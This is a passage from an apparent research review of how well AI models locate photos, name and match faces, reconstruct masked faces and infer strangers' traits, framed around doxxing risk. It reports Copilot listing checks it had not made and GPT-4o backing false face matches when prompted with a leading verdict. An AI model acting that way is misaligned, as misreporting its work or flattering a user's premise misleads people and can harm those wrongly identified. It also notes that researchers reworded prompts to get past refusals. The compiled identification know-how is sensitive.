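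The choice of images explains most of the gap between 61% and 11.6%. About 85% of the social media set contained text, while a random stretch of road may have no signs. Grainge and colleagues suggest that the models are better at recognising people's surroundings than places in general, but the text alone may be enough to explain the gap. On two sets of ordinary photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, GPT-4.1 located 19% and 23% of the photos to within 1 km, which is much closer to the DoxBench results.

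*From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they did better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data. Success depended mainly on urban settings, outdoor scenes, street-level views and recognisable landmarks. A video of a street argument in Los Angeles is therefore much easier to locate than one from a village that few people have photographed.

The rule for scoring answers can change the result even when the photos and the model stay the same. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEO-Detective*, also ran o3 on the DoxBench photos, but they compared place names instead of measuring distances. On the photos they rated easy or moderate, o3 named the right state for 64% to 79% and the right city for only 17% to 25%. Luo and colleagues had found that nearly all of its answers were in the right metropolitan area. The most likely reason for the difference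 is that answering "Los Angeles" for a photo taken in a neighbouring town gives the right metropolitan area but the wrong city.

How often a model answers also varies from one test to the next. GPT-4o gave no usable answer 11% of the time in Grainge and colleagues' test and 87% of the time in Luo and colleagues'. The two groups used different photos and worded their requests differently, and it is hard to say which mattered more. A poor score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can't locate photos.

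### What zooming and web search add

Zooming in helps a model read a shop sign that is too small to make out in the full picture. With web search, it can then check which towns have a shop of that name, or whether a building it has guessed matches the one in the picture.

Luo and colleagues ran o3 with and without web search on the same 50 Street View scenes, so the comparison is fairer than the earlier figures, which came from different photos. With search, o3's median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km, and the number of scenes it located to within 564 metres rose from eight to 17.

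The researchers then retried about 30 photos on which o3 had missed by more than 30 km or given no usable answer, this time with both zoom and search. The number of correct neighbourhoods rose from one to nine, and the number of correct streets from one to three. Some of this improvement might have happened without the tools, because a photo chosen because the first answer was bad will often get a better one on a second try.

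Web search seems to help more with pinpointing a place within a city than with finding the city. When Shi and colleagues let GPT-5-mini search the web, the share of its guesses within 1 km rose from 7.6% to 11.0%, but the share within 25 km fell slightly, to 37.5%. A more structured method that the researchers designed placed 17.0% of guesses within 1 km and 48.4% within 25 km. Someone who just uploads a photo and asks where it was taken would probably get results closer to the earlier figures than to those of the structured method.

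Zhang and colleagues' agent, GEO-Detective, chooses among several tools according to how hard a photo looks to locate. One tool is reverse image search, which looks online for copies of a picture or similar pictures. The researchers compared the agent with o3 alone on 1,000 Flickr photos. Of the 349 photos they rated difficult, o3 placed 9.7% in the right city and the agent placed 11.7%. Of the 97 rated very difficult, o3 placed 8.2% correctly and the agent 9.3%, a difference of one photo. The agent did slightly worse than o3 on photos rated moderate, and it brought little or no overall gain on DoxBench.

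The agent had a larger effect on how often the model answered. On the difficult photos, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 45.8% to 22.6%. That is about 80 more answers, but only about seven more correct cities and 16 more correct countries, so most of the additional answers were wrong. This matters for viral clips because a user who might have given up after an "unknown" may instead act on a wrong address.

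An older experiment found that reverse image search could make a model worse at locating images. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025), Jay, Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top ten results from Google Lens, an image search tool, for each street view. The model's median error rose from 197 km to 368 km. The researchers think irrelevant results distracted it. They report that the share of images placed in the correct country fell from 80% to 4%. That is hard to reconcile with a median error of 368 km, so part of the drop may come from a fault in the scoring.

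### Comparisons with the tools people already use

Bellingcat, whose investigators locate photos by hand, has repeatedly tested chatbots on its staff's own holiday photos. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, republished by the investigative journalism network GIJN, describes the two rounds from 2025. In June, Bellingcat gave 25 photos to 20 models, scored each answer from 0 to 10, and compared the results with those of Google Lens. *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (The Map Room, 2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens and the rest did worse.

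Two months later, Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of the photos, leaving out five it had since published. Google's AI Mode, a search feature that runs on a version of Gemini, ranked first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the OpenAI model that had ranked first in June. One photo showed a Dutch beach hotel with a Ferris wheel behind it. Most of the older models had identified the right country but the wrong town. Two versions of GPT-5 placed it in France, and only AI Mode named the correct town.

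Twenty holiday photos are too few to rank 24 models with much confidence, so the tests are more useful as a record of how the models have changed. According to GIJN, Bellingcat found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot imitated human investigators' methods but couldn't locate images on its own. By April 2025 the models had "improved dramatically", Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat said in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted. Higgins compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, which works faster but still requires the cook to check the result.

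That seems right for an investigator who already has the skill. An ordinary viewer may gain more, because the model also supplies knowledge the viewer lacks, such as what a Spanish number plate looks like. The DoxBench comparison supports this, since the better models came within 564 metres two or three times as often as the non-experts.

A test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, published in Columbia Journalism Review, had a more negative result. The center gave seven chatbots ten photos by professional photojournalists and asked for the place, the date and the photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers (5%) got all three right. This figure is a poor measure of how well the chatbots locate photos, because they identified the place more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer.

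The test also suited reverse image search, an older tool, because news sites had published all ten photos and a search could find copies with a caption and a credit. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for those words. One of them mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for a kitchen shelled in Ukraine, because the same description fitted both. Columbia Journalism Review suggests that models may be more useful for pictures with no earlier copies online. A bystander's new clip often has none, but once it has spread, a search for copies may lead back to the first upload, where the caption gives the location.

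Some of the wrong answers were very convincing. Microsoft's Copilot placed a photo of the Myanmar earthquake at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, named a photographer, and listed checks that it had not made.

### Newer models and video

In the most recent of these experiments, Shi and colleagues assembled 525 outdoor photos from six regions of the world and removed those with famous landmarks. Using the researchers' method and web search, Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within 1 km of their true location and 58.5% within 25 km. Its median error was 9 km, but a few guesses were so far off that its mean error was 521 km. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% within 1 km and had a median error of 29 km.

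Both are small, cheap models, and the method cost 12 to 17 cents per photo. The results are best read as a minimum for what larger current models can do. However, more than half of the photos came from older public collections, and some of them may have been in the models' training data.

Open-weight models are catching up, at least in finding the city. In the test by Grainge and colleagues, the best open-weight model came within 1 km on 36% of the social media images, against 61% for GPT-4.1. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* describes a small open model built for geolocation. In a test chosen by its developers, it found the right city 72.7% of the time, compared with 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.1% for GPT-5. However, finding the right city is much less precise than finding the right street.

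All of these experiments used still photos. The closest evidence for video comes from Jay and colleagues, who let models request more Street View images from the same spot. GPT-4o's mean error fell from 861 km with one view to 679 km with two, and by the fifth view it was 28% lower than with one. The total reduction was 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

A clip that pans across a street would offer a similar advantage, but one that shows the same counter for forty seconds would offer almost none. The models in the experiment could also choose where to look, and the images were steady, while a bystander's phone may catch a useful sign only briefly and blur it. But video has sound, and an accent or a station announcement could help narrow down the location, which none of these tests measured.

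### From a place to a name

None of these experiments tried to name anyone. How much a location helps to identify someone depends on their connection to the place. Knowing the stadium didn't help anyone to name the baseball fan, because thousands of people visit a stadium and don't stay there. Similarly, knowing which busy street a pedestrian was filmed on does little to identify them, though it can add to other clues, such as personal traits that a model infers from the video.

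A person at work is much easier to trace from a location. A guess accurate to within 564 metres covers about one square kilometre, which in a city may contain hundreds of businesses but perhaps only one from a chain with green aprons. Together with the half-logo, that guess could be enough to find the shop. A guess accurate only to within 25 km covers almost 2,000 square kilometres and might leave dozens of branches to check.

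A home is the most revealing place to locate, because public records often link an address to a name. The DoxBench models were least accurate at locating homes, but someone who posts frequently gives a searcher many chances. If a model had a 17% chance of locating each photo of someone's home street, and the photos were independent, it would have an 84% chance of locating at least one of ten. The true figure would be lower because real photos of one street share many clues, and the searcher would still have to tell the correct locations from the wrong ones. Someone who appears in a single clip filmed by a stranger is better protected, because the searcher doesn't get these repeated chances.

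### Harm, and uses in journalism and rescue

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, published in 2026, argues that models that can work out where a photo was taken turn ordinary photos into sensitive personal information. The campaign group says most people don't know that a photo can be located even after its GPS data has been removed. It lists covert surveillance, doxxing, discriminatory policing and profiling as immediate risks, along with threats that mainly affect women. It also expects people to speak and protest less freely if any picture of them can reveal where they were, and warns that social media companies could sell the locations they infer.

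The report came out of the same project as the study by Grainge and colleagues, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, so the two are not independent evidence of what models can do. The experiments support some of the report's concerns better than others. The risk of doxxing from a single photo is real but uneven, high when a sign is legible and low on a nondescript road. Surveillance depends less on locating any one photo accurately. At 17 cents per photo, a police force or a company could process 100,000 photos from a protest movement's accounts for $17,000, and even a success rate of one in four would locate 25,000 of them.

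Models also tend to give more detail about a location than people consider appropriate. Yang et al. (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested 14 models and found that they often revealed too much in sensitive contexts. A less precise answer, such as the city without the street, would remove much of the danger to the person in the picture.

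It would also remove part of the benefit. Journalists who check whether a video of an air strike is genuine often need the exact street, and Bellingcat's investigators value the models for details they might have missed, such as a type of vegetation or a style of building. They treat a model's answer as a lead to verify. A viewer who is angry at a shop worker has less reason to be careful, because a mistake would harm the worker rather than the viewer.

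The case for using these models in rescue work is currently weaker. Grainge and colleagues name disaster response as a possible benefit, but they note that it requires models that can locate scenes without distinctive details, and their results on such scenes were poor. Current evidence suggests that a model is more likely to find the street in a selfie taken outside a café than to locate a photo of a flooded valley, which may show only water, trees and a roof.

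## Experiments on recognising and matching faces

A face can help identify someone in a clip even when nobody knows where it was filmed. Software can recognise a face that appeared with a name in its training data, compare two photos to judge whether they show the same person, or search a large collection for an unknown face. By itself, a vision-language model can recognise many well-known people and compare two photos, though it is less reliable at comparing them than dedicated face recognition software. It has no collection of faces to search.

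### Naming a face from memory

*Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (Webster and Furon, 2025) measured how many people a model can name from a photo. The researchers gave four models one picture each of 4,000 people from a public research collection and had the models produce about ten possible names for each person. GPT-4o's guesses included the right name for 52.5% of the people, Gemini 1.5 Pro's for 33.5% and Qwen2-72B's for 22.8%. The figure for Pixtral-12B, a smaller open-weight model, was 8.4%. Some models refused direct requests, so the researchers worded theirs to avoid a refusal. The rates therefore show what the models had learned, and an ordinary user might have received far fewer names.

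A list of ten names is of limited use to someone who can't tell which one is right. To filter the guesses, the researchers mixed them with 10,000 other names and used CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, to pick the best fit. When they set the filter so that 95% of the remaining names were correct, GPT-4o's share fell to 22.3% and Gemini's to 19.3%. Without the filter, invented names far outnumbered correct ones.

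CLIP could also name people without guesses from a chatbot. Webster and Furon had it score each person's photos against about a million names, most of them from Wikipedia pages on living people. They accepted the name that came first most often, but only if it was well ahead of the runner-up. The most vulnerable version of CLIP named about a third of roughly 8,000 people, with fewer than one wrong name in 200. With ten photos per person instead of several hundred, it named 19%. Other versions did much worse at the same precision, and one large version named fewer than 1%, so larger models are not always better at this.

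These people were easy test cases. The collection holds several hundred photos of each on average, and about 7,000 of the 8,000 had names that appeared more than ten times in the captions of a large training set. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be able to identify more people, though probably not a shop worker with one photo online.

### Names that survive anonymisation

Some developers have tried to keep names out of their models by removing them from captions or blurring faces in the training images, but neither method has worked reliably.

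Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *The Phantom Menace*, showed five open-weight models about 25,000 pictures of 500 celebrities, after discarding those in which the person's name was legible. The developers of three of the models had used only captions without names in the last stage of training. These models still named celebrities about as often as the other two, whose captions included some of the names. The highest average rate was 9.6% of pictures, for LLaVA-1.5, when the request mentioned that the person was a celebrity. Even when asked only to describe the picture, the models gave a correct name at average rates of up to 1.4%.

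The models had probably learned the names earlier. Developers usually build a vision-language model from a vision encoder and a language model, both already trained on largely unfiltered web data, and later training on clean captions does not erase what they learned. In line with this, the models most often named the celebrities whose names appeared most often in a large web dataset.

Blurring the faces in training images also gave incomplete protection. The developers of DataComp, a large set of captioned web images, blurred the faces to protect privacy, but a version of CLIP trained on it still named 36% of the people in Webster and Furon's test at 95% precision. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers cropped the test photos to the face alone, and to 0.25% when they kept the whole photo but heavily blurred the face. This model apparently needed both the face and what surrounds it, such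 as the hair.

Heavy blurring of the uploaded photo stopped CLIP almost completely, but a coarse mosaic had little effect on LLaVA-1.5 in tests by Caldarella and colleagues. When they reduced each face to a grid of ten by ten squares, the share of pictures in which LLaVA-1.5 named the celebrity fell only from 9.6% to 8.8%, and one of the other models improved. With the background replaced as well, LLaVA-1.5 named the celebrity in 7.6% of pictures. Naming the same celebrity every time would have scored about 0.2%, so lucky guesses do not explain these results.

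The two results may be compatible. A ten-by-ten grid keeps the rough colours of a face, and the celebrity's hair, build and clothes stay visible. Caldarella and colleagues also counted every correct name, however many wrong ones the model gave, while Webster and Furon counted only names that passed a strict filter. A model guessing from hair and build could score reasonably well on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

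### Comparing two photos

Researchers began testing chatbots on face comparison soon after chatbots could accept images, though the models in these early studies are now old. According to *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 study by DeAndres-Tame and colleagues found ChatGPT 93.5% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used set of web photos. Another 2024 study, by Hassanpour and colleagues, tested ChatGPT on faces, age and gender. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) credits that study with revealing the privacy risks of such requests. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces and found that even GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had much room for improvement.

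Accuracy depends heavily on the photos. The best open model in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's test averaged 81%. It judged 93% of LFW pairs correctly, but only 66% of pairs in which the photos were taken many years apart. On those pairs, guessing would have scored 50%, and a dedicated face recognition model scored 98%. Larger models were not always more accurate. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70%, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 77%.

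The table shows the share of true matches that the best general model and the best dedicated model miss in each test when their thresholds are strict enough to make false matches rare. This is a better guide to search performance than accuracy on an even mix of matching and non-matching pairs, because nearly every comparison in a search is between different people.

| Test | False match rate | Missed by general model | Missed by dedicated model |
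|---|---|---|---|
| Sony and colleagues, web photos of 50,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 49.8% | 0.7% |
| Sony and colleagues, photos and video frames | 1 in 10,000 | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| Sony and colleagues, photos and video frames | 1 in 1,000,000 | 38.1% | 17.0% |
| Estrada-Real and colleagues, LFW | 1 in 10,000 | 21.4% | 6.1% |

Sony and colleagues took face embeddings from these models' vision encoders and compared them as a face recognition system would, rather than asking the models a question. General models also did better when more of the picture was included. One missed 35% of true matches in tightly cropped LFW photos but only 18% when the hair, shoulders and background were visible. Dedicated face recognition models got worse with the same change because they are trained on tight crops.

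Estrada-Real and colleagues asked four open-weight models for a similarity score and a written reason for each of 200,000 LFW pairs. Google's Gemma 4 did best. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, its error rate was 1.3%, against 5.6% for the best dedicated model. But at a stricter threshold, which allowed one false match in 10,000, it missed 21.4% of true matches, and the other three missed 43% to 65%. One likely reason is that the models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, so many pairs had the same score and no threshold could separate them. Having one model combine the judgments of two others reduced the lowest error rate to 1.06%, but that combination missed 30.5% of true matches at the stricter threshold.

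Gemma's win at the looser threshold is less impressive than it looks. The dedicated model AdaFace missed about 6% of true matches in the newer test, although Sony and colleagues found that it missed less than 1% on LFW at the same false match rate. Its misses in the newer test also barely rose when the threshold became ten times stricter. This suggests that about 6% of the pairs failed for a reason other than AdaFace's ability to match faces, perhaps because the software cropped the wrong face from a group photo. Gemma may also have seen the photos in training, since LFW has been public for years.

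The results on faces from video are poorer. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* compared sets of photos and video frames, averaging all the scores for each pair of sets. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the best of its eight small open models found only 26% of the true matches. On another test set, balanced by ethnicity, all eight models did worst on African faces. Even the most accurate model had an error rate of 35% for African faces, compared with 21% for Asian faces. On the set with video frames, five of the eight models had their highest error rate on white faces.

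Infrared footage is even harder for general models, which have learned mainly from ordinary colour photos. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested models on matching ordinary photos to near-infrared ones. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, the best model found 86% of true matches in one dataset and 35% in another, while dedicated software found nearly all of them in both.

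Most of these benchmarks tested only open models, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current chatbots recognise and match faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel explain that the licences of the photo sets prevented them from testing commercial models.

### Asking a model to check a match

A viewer who already has a possible match might ask a chatbot for a second opinion. Sony and colleagues tested this on a small scale with GPT-4o, using 200 LFW pairs, half of which AdaFace had misjudged. When they asked neutrally whether the two photos showed the same person, GPT-4o was right about all 200 pairs. When they instead stated AdaFace's verdict and asked for the reasons behind it, GPT-4o was right about only 16 of the 100 pairs AdaFace had misjudged, and it supported 44 of the 50 false matches among them.

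The perfect score may be partly due to photos in GPT-4o's training data. Still, the experiment suggests that a general model can correct a specialised one, and that a leading question can undo the correction. If a viewer finds a promising face and asks a chatbot to explain why it is the same person, the chatbot may give plausible reasons for a false match.

Models can give accurate reasons for a high similarity score even when the faces belong to different people. Estrada-Real and colleagues describe one such pair, which all four models scored highly. One explanation listed similar eyebrows, eyes, noses, mouths and jawlines. The two faces did have these similarities, which are common among strangers.

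### Faces invented under a mask

AI unmasking adds another source of error, because the face being matched is partly made up. After the false identifications in Minneapolis, Cooper and Farid (2026) measured how closely these AI-generated faces resemble the real ones.

The researchers first removed the lower half of 400 faces, split evenly between men and women and among four ethnic groups, and had an image generator fill in the missing part. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on all 400 faces. Grok had no interface for automated image editing, so they tested it on 80 faces entered by hand. The face recognition system ArcFace then compared each result with the original photo and gave a similarity score between −1 and 1.

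For comparison, 100 pairs of photos that showed the same person in different settings averaged 0.71, while pairs of different people of the same gender and ethnic group averaged 0.04. The reconstructed faces fell in between, averaging 0.52 for Gemini, 0.51 for Grok and 0.34 for ChatGPT. A second face recognition system, AdaFace, gave similar results.

This test was too easy in one respect, because the reconstruction and the original had the same pose and lighting, and too hard in another, because a real mask reveals something of the shape beneath it. Cooper and Farid therefore collected press photos of 91 US senators wearing masks and compared the unmasked versions with the senators' official portraits. ChatGPT averaged 0.41 and Gemini 0.37. The researchers did not include Grok, the tool people had used in Minneapolis, in this test.

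The next table gives the share of true matches that ArcFace missed as its threshold became stricter. The senators' results combine ChatGPT and Gemini.

| False match rate | Unmasked senators missed | Ordinary same-person pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.0000% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 0.0000% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 0.0006% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 0.0049% |

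At the strictest threshold, more than half of the unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits, compared with about 0.005% of the ordinary pairs. With AdaFace, 44.5% of the senators failed to match.

The smallest percentages are estimates, since one miss among 100 ordinary pairs would already be 1%. The strictest threshold is also an estimate, based on a bell curve that Cooper and Farid fitted to the scores for pairs of different people. The 400 faces can form at most 79,800 pairs, too few to observe an error that happens once in a million. Neither problem changes the conclusion, because the gap between the columns is so large.

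Almost half of the unmasked senators did match, but the eyes and forehead were visible in the original photos and may account for much of the similarity. Cooper and Farid do not report how well the masked photos matched the portraits before reconstruction, so the generators' contribution is unknown and may even be negative. The researchers also note that a generator may do better with public figures because its training data included images of them. This would not apply to a federal agent or a masked protester.

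The same photo can also produce very different faces. When the researchers had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, while Gemini's ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. Someone who already suspects a particular person could keep generating faces until one resembled that person.

### One face against a billion photos

Even a very low false match rate produces many errors in a large collection. For one face compared with a billion photos of other people, at a rate of one in a million, the expected number of false matches is

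1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

If the index holds one photo of the right person and it passes the threshold, about 1,000 photos of other people pass too, so a photo picked at random from these matches would show the right person about 0.1% of the time. A viewer who reads "one in a million" as the chance that a given match is wrong would be 99.9999% confident in the same photo.

The engine would need a false match rate of one in a billion for no more than one false match to be expected. But a stricter threshold also misses more true matches. In Sony and colleagues' test with video frames, the lowest share of true matches missed by any dedicated model rose from 4.6% at a false match rate of one in 10,000 to 17.0% at one in a million, which is still a thousand times the rate the engine would need.

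Face search engines show the most similar faces first, which helps users find the right person. Cooper and Farid's scores allow a rough estimate of how much this helps. Pairs of different people averaged 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes, a threshold of about 0.42 would produce one false match per million comparisons, and the closest lookalike among a billion strangers would score about 0.52. Two good photos of the same person average 0.71, so the right person would usually come first if the index contains them.

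An unmasked face does much worse. Its score against the real person averages about 0.4, so thousands of strangers in an index of a billion would rank above that person.

Real collections include people of every age, gender and ethnic group. Most of these people are easier to tell apart than Cooper and Farid's pairs, so there are fewer false matches than in this calculation. Siblings and twins are harder to tell apart and add some false matches back.

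A vision-language model would be too slow to take over this search by comparing photos one by one. The tests in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* took about 20 days on a powerful chip for each model. They covered 10,000 pairs of photo sets, with an average of 20 images per set. That comes to perhaps four million comparisons, or two or three per second. At that speed, one chip would need more than ten years to compare a single face with a billion photos. A face search engine is far faster because it compares embeddings it has already computed. A model is more useful after the search, when it can read the linked pages or look again at the first few faces.

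### Why a false match can look convincing

Someone who searches for a face sees a page of results and has no reason to think about the billion comparisons behind it. If the right person is missing from the index, the top result is still the most similar face among a billion, so it will probably look very like the person in the clip.

Checking faces by eye is less reliable than most people would expect. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) summarises several tests in which untrained people judged whether two photos showed the same person, where guessing would score 50%. In one, 60 people averaged 66%. In two others, for which researchers had chosen difficult pairs, the median score was 68% in one and between 56% and 64% in the other. The top results of a face search are also difficult to tell apart from the person in the original photo, because the search engine discards strangers who look obviously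 different.

Several results for one name can make a false match more convincing. The calculation above counts photos, and a single lookalike may have dozens online. If one photo passes the threshold, others may too, and a viewer could easily mistake five pictures of the same wrong person for five pieces of evidence. The linked pages then give a job and a home town, and if either happens to fit the clip, the match will seem confirmed.

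### Blurred frames

Matching faces is harder in a viral clip than in posed photos. In NIST figures cited by Sony and colleagues, the leading system missed 0.07% of true matches between visa-style photos at one false match in 10,000. The best system missed 3.4% when the photos showed people at a border kiosk who were not cooperating with the camera, though part of that increase comes from a threshold ten times stricter. Even the kiosk is a more favourable setting than a shop where a bystander films a moving worker from across the room.

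Blur removes the fine detail that distinguishes one face from another, such as the exact shape of the eyelids or nostrils. It leaves the outline, colouring and hairline, which many people share. Without the fine detail, the true match scores lower and some strangers score higher. Low resolution has the same effect. Enlarging a face that is 20 pixels wide does not restore the missing detail, and an AI tool that sharpens it can only add made-up detail, as an unmasking tool does.

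A phone records about 1,200 frames in a forty-second video, and a searcher can choose the sharpest or average the scores from several. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* credits such averaging for much of the models' better performance on the test set with more images per person. Averaging helps less when all the frames have the same fault, for example when the camera was too far away throughout.

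### A dozen candidates instead of a billion

Both the search problem and the weakness of vision-language models matter less when other clues have already left only a few candidates. If the half-logo and the bus stop have led a viewer to one shop, and its website shows photos of twelve employees, a false match rate of one in 10,000 gives about a 0.12% chance of a false match with any of them. A model that did as well as Gemma 4 on LFW would miss about one true match in five, and probably more with a frame from a phone video, but it would rarely pick the wrong employee.

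Even an unmasked face might be of some use here. With a false match rate of one in 100, the generators' faces matched 92% of the senators. At that rate, the chance of a false match among twelve colleagues would be about 11%, which is far too high to justify an accusation, though it might not stop an angry viewer from making one.

These figures assume the viewer keeps to the threshold and accepts that there may be no match. Someone who is sure the person in the clip is one of the twelve will choose the most similar face, as viewers may have done with the bystander at the Coldplay concert.

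## Experiments on finding an employer and building a profile

Comparing a face with those of twelve colleagues is much easier than searching a billion photos, but someone first has to work out who employs the person in the clip. Researchers have mostly tested whether vision-language models can guess an occupation from a picture, so it is unknown how often they can identify an employer. Models are very good at linking scattered facts to one person when they are given all the facts, but they do worse when they have to find them on the web, especially for people with little public presence.

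### How a picture shows where someone works

The most direct clue to an employer is its name on a uniform, a badge, a van or a sign behind the till. Anyone can read a clear sign, so a model helps mainly when the text is partial or in an unfamiliar language. A chain often uses the same apron, shelving and price labels in every branch, so a regular customer might recognise the interior with no logo in view, as might a model trained on many captioned photos of such shops.

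*UnifiedVisual* (2025), a dataset for training vision-language models, includes a sample answer which concludes that the people in a photo are probably in the US Navy, because they wear white dress uniforms, black neckerchiefs and rank insignia. Control consoles, charts and windows that seem to overlook water suggest that they are on the bridge of a warship. This is an easy case because military uniforms are partly meant to show which force someone belongs to. The black T-shirt and trousers that many restaurant staff wear would reveal far less about their employer.

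Even a legible logo can lead to the wrong employer. A franchise owner may run the shop, an agency may supply the staff, and a delivery rider with a branded bag may be self-employed. Someone in a company T-shirt may just have been given it.

The employer matters partly because knowing it rules out most candidates. Suppose the chain with the green aprons has 20,000 employees in 800 shops, in a country with 60 million adults. Recognising the apron rules out all but one adult in 3,000, and finding the right shop leaves about 25 people. A first name on the apron's badge may reduce that to one.

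Hostile viewers who learn where someone works can also complain to the employer. The man filmed heckling a Green Bay Packers fan lost his job after viewers found out where he worked, and the Hammonton school district received dozens of demands to fire a woman it had never employed. Viewers can complain without knowing the worker's name, because a manager who receives a link to the clip will usually recognise the worker.

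### What researchers have measured instead

No published study seems to have directly measured how often a model names the right employer from an image. The closest studies test for occupation, which is much less specific, since a huge number of people are shop assistants but only about 25 might work at a particular branch.

*DSO* (2025), a study of bias, asks models which of several people in a picture is most likely to have a given job, judging by clothing, tools and setting. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), five models had to choose a person's occupation from a list, both with and without explaining their choices. Smiles were cited in one explanation as a sign of a homemaker and in another as a sign of an engineer. In a third, the model suggested that a person with dreadlocks and an open mouth might be a musician. Models that have to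 pick a job apparently give reasons for their choice even when the picture contains hardly any evidence.

Other studies are related but don't directly test whether a model can identify a stranger's employer. *DICL-Qwen3VL* (2026) describes a model for safety inspections that detects whether someone on a work site is wearing workwear, but not which company it belongs to. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on privacy in smart glasses, tests what a model can infer about the person who posted an image. It covers where they live and their income, sex and interests, but not their employer. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* cites a finding that leading models inferred private attributes with 76.4% accuracy from images with no people in them. This suggests that surroundings alone can reveal a lot, though the figure covers a mixture of attributes.

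A direct test of whether models can identify an employer would need photos of people at work whose employers are known, sorted by whether the employer's name is legible. Without the sorting, a high score might only show that models can read the name. Running the same photos through an ordinary image search would also help, because it may already recognise a well-known uniform.

### Guessing personal traits from everyday videos

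*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant test on video. The researchers collected 508 videos, with a median length of 26 seconds, that 58 people in China had published on social media. They asked several models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to infer seven traits of the person who had posted each video. Sixty human judges, with an average age of 23, did the same for ten videos each. Both the models and the judges could answer "unknown".

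The paper calls the models' abilities "superhuman". Its highest accuracy for occupation is 77%, from GPT-4o mini working from single frames, compared with 30% for the judges, who always gave an answer. But GPT-4o mini answered in only 3.5% of cases, so it named the right occupation in less than 3% of all cases.

The table compares the judges with Qwen-VL-Max, a model that took the full videos as input and answered more often than most models. The last column counts unanswered videos as misses. The judges' figure for home area does too, and that was the only trait they sometimes left unanswered.

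| Trait | Options | Judges correct | Model correct when it answered | Model correct, all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 67% | 79% | 59% |
| Age group | 6 | 56% | 50% | 40% |
| Education | 5 | 38% | 36% | 25% |
| Marital status | 4 | 48% | 67% | 24% |
| Monthly income | 6 | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| Home area | Free text | 21% | 37% | 28% |
| Occupation | 22 | 30% | 35% | 27% |

Counted this way, the model beat the judges only on home area. Another model, Qwen-VL-Plus, gave an occupation for 92% of the videos and was right for 32% of all videos, barely ahead of the judges. Even this comparison is rough, because the judges made only 600 judgments. If each video received six, as the paper reports, they saw only about 100 of the 508 videos.

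A model could still help someone search for a stranger if it answered only when it had good evidence, but these models could not reliably tell when they were right. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B was more confident about an occupation, it was more likely to be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence predicted its accuracy well when it was given sampled frames but poorly when it was given the full video. The judges' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. They also seemed to rely on stereotypes, choosing marketing or sales for 16% of the people although fewer than 2% worked in it.

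How long a person was visible affected accuracy most. Across all traits, average accuracy rose from 12% for videos that showed people least to 39% for those that showed them most, and accuracy for occupation rose by about 25 percentage points. Accuracy was 44% for close-ups and 37% for long shots, and it was about nine points higher for videos longer than 40 seconds than for those of 20 to 40 seconds. Topic also mattered, with the models guessing the right age group for 80% of fashion videos but only 23% of pet videos.

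Accuracy was highest, at 42%, for videos with at most two kinds of object, and lowest, at 29%, for those with three to five. Zhang and colleagues also hid one kind of object at a time and repeated the questions. Hiding people lowered the accuracy for occupation by seven points. Hiding mobile phones raised the accuracy for home area by almost nine, although the model's output had listed phones as important evidence. A model's stated reasons may therefore mislead viewers who use them to judge its answers.

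The researchers think that models infer traits partly by following what people do over time. In one video, someone explores a shopping mall and keeps filming the air-conditioning systems, and the model inferred that the person was an engineer or technical developer. But when the researchers shuffled the frames, accuracy at inferring occupation fell only from 43% to 39%, which they do not mark as a statistically significant difference. Most of the evidence seems to be visible whatever order the frames are in.

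These people had filmed their own lives and chosen what to post. In a bystander's clip of a shop worker, the occupation is obvious and the worker had no say in what was shown. The other traits do little to identify the worker on their own, though an age group could help to pick the worker out from 25 colleagues. The study also left out sound and web search. The worker's voice, or a customer reading the name badge aloud, could reveal more than anything in the picture.

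### Linking the pieces to one person

A profile is useful to a searcher only if all its details belong to the same person. MultiPriv, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests whether models can link details to the right person, using 40 synthetic people, each with ten images and a written description. It also includes 1,119 images for simpler tasks, covers 36 kinds of private information, and has 7,414 questions in English and Chinese.

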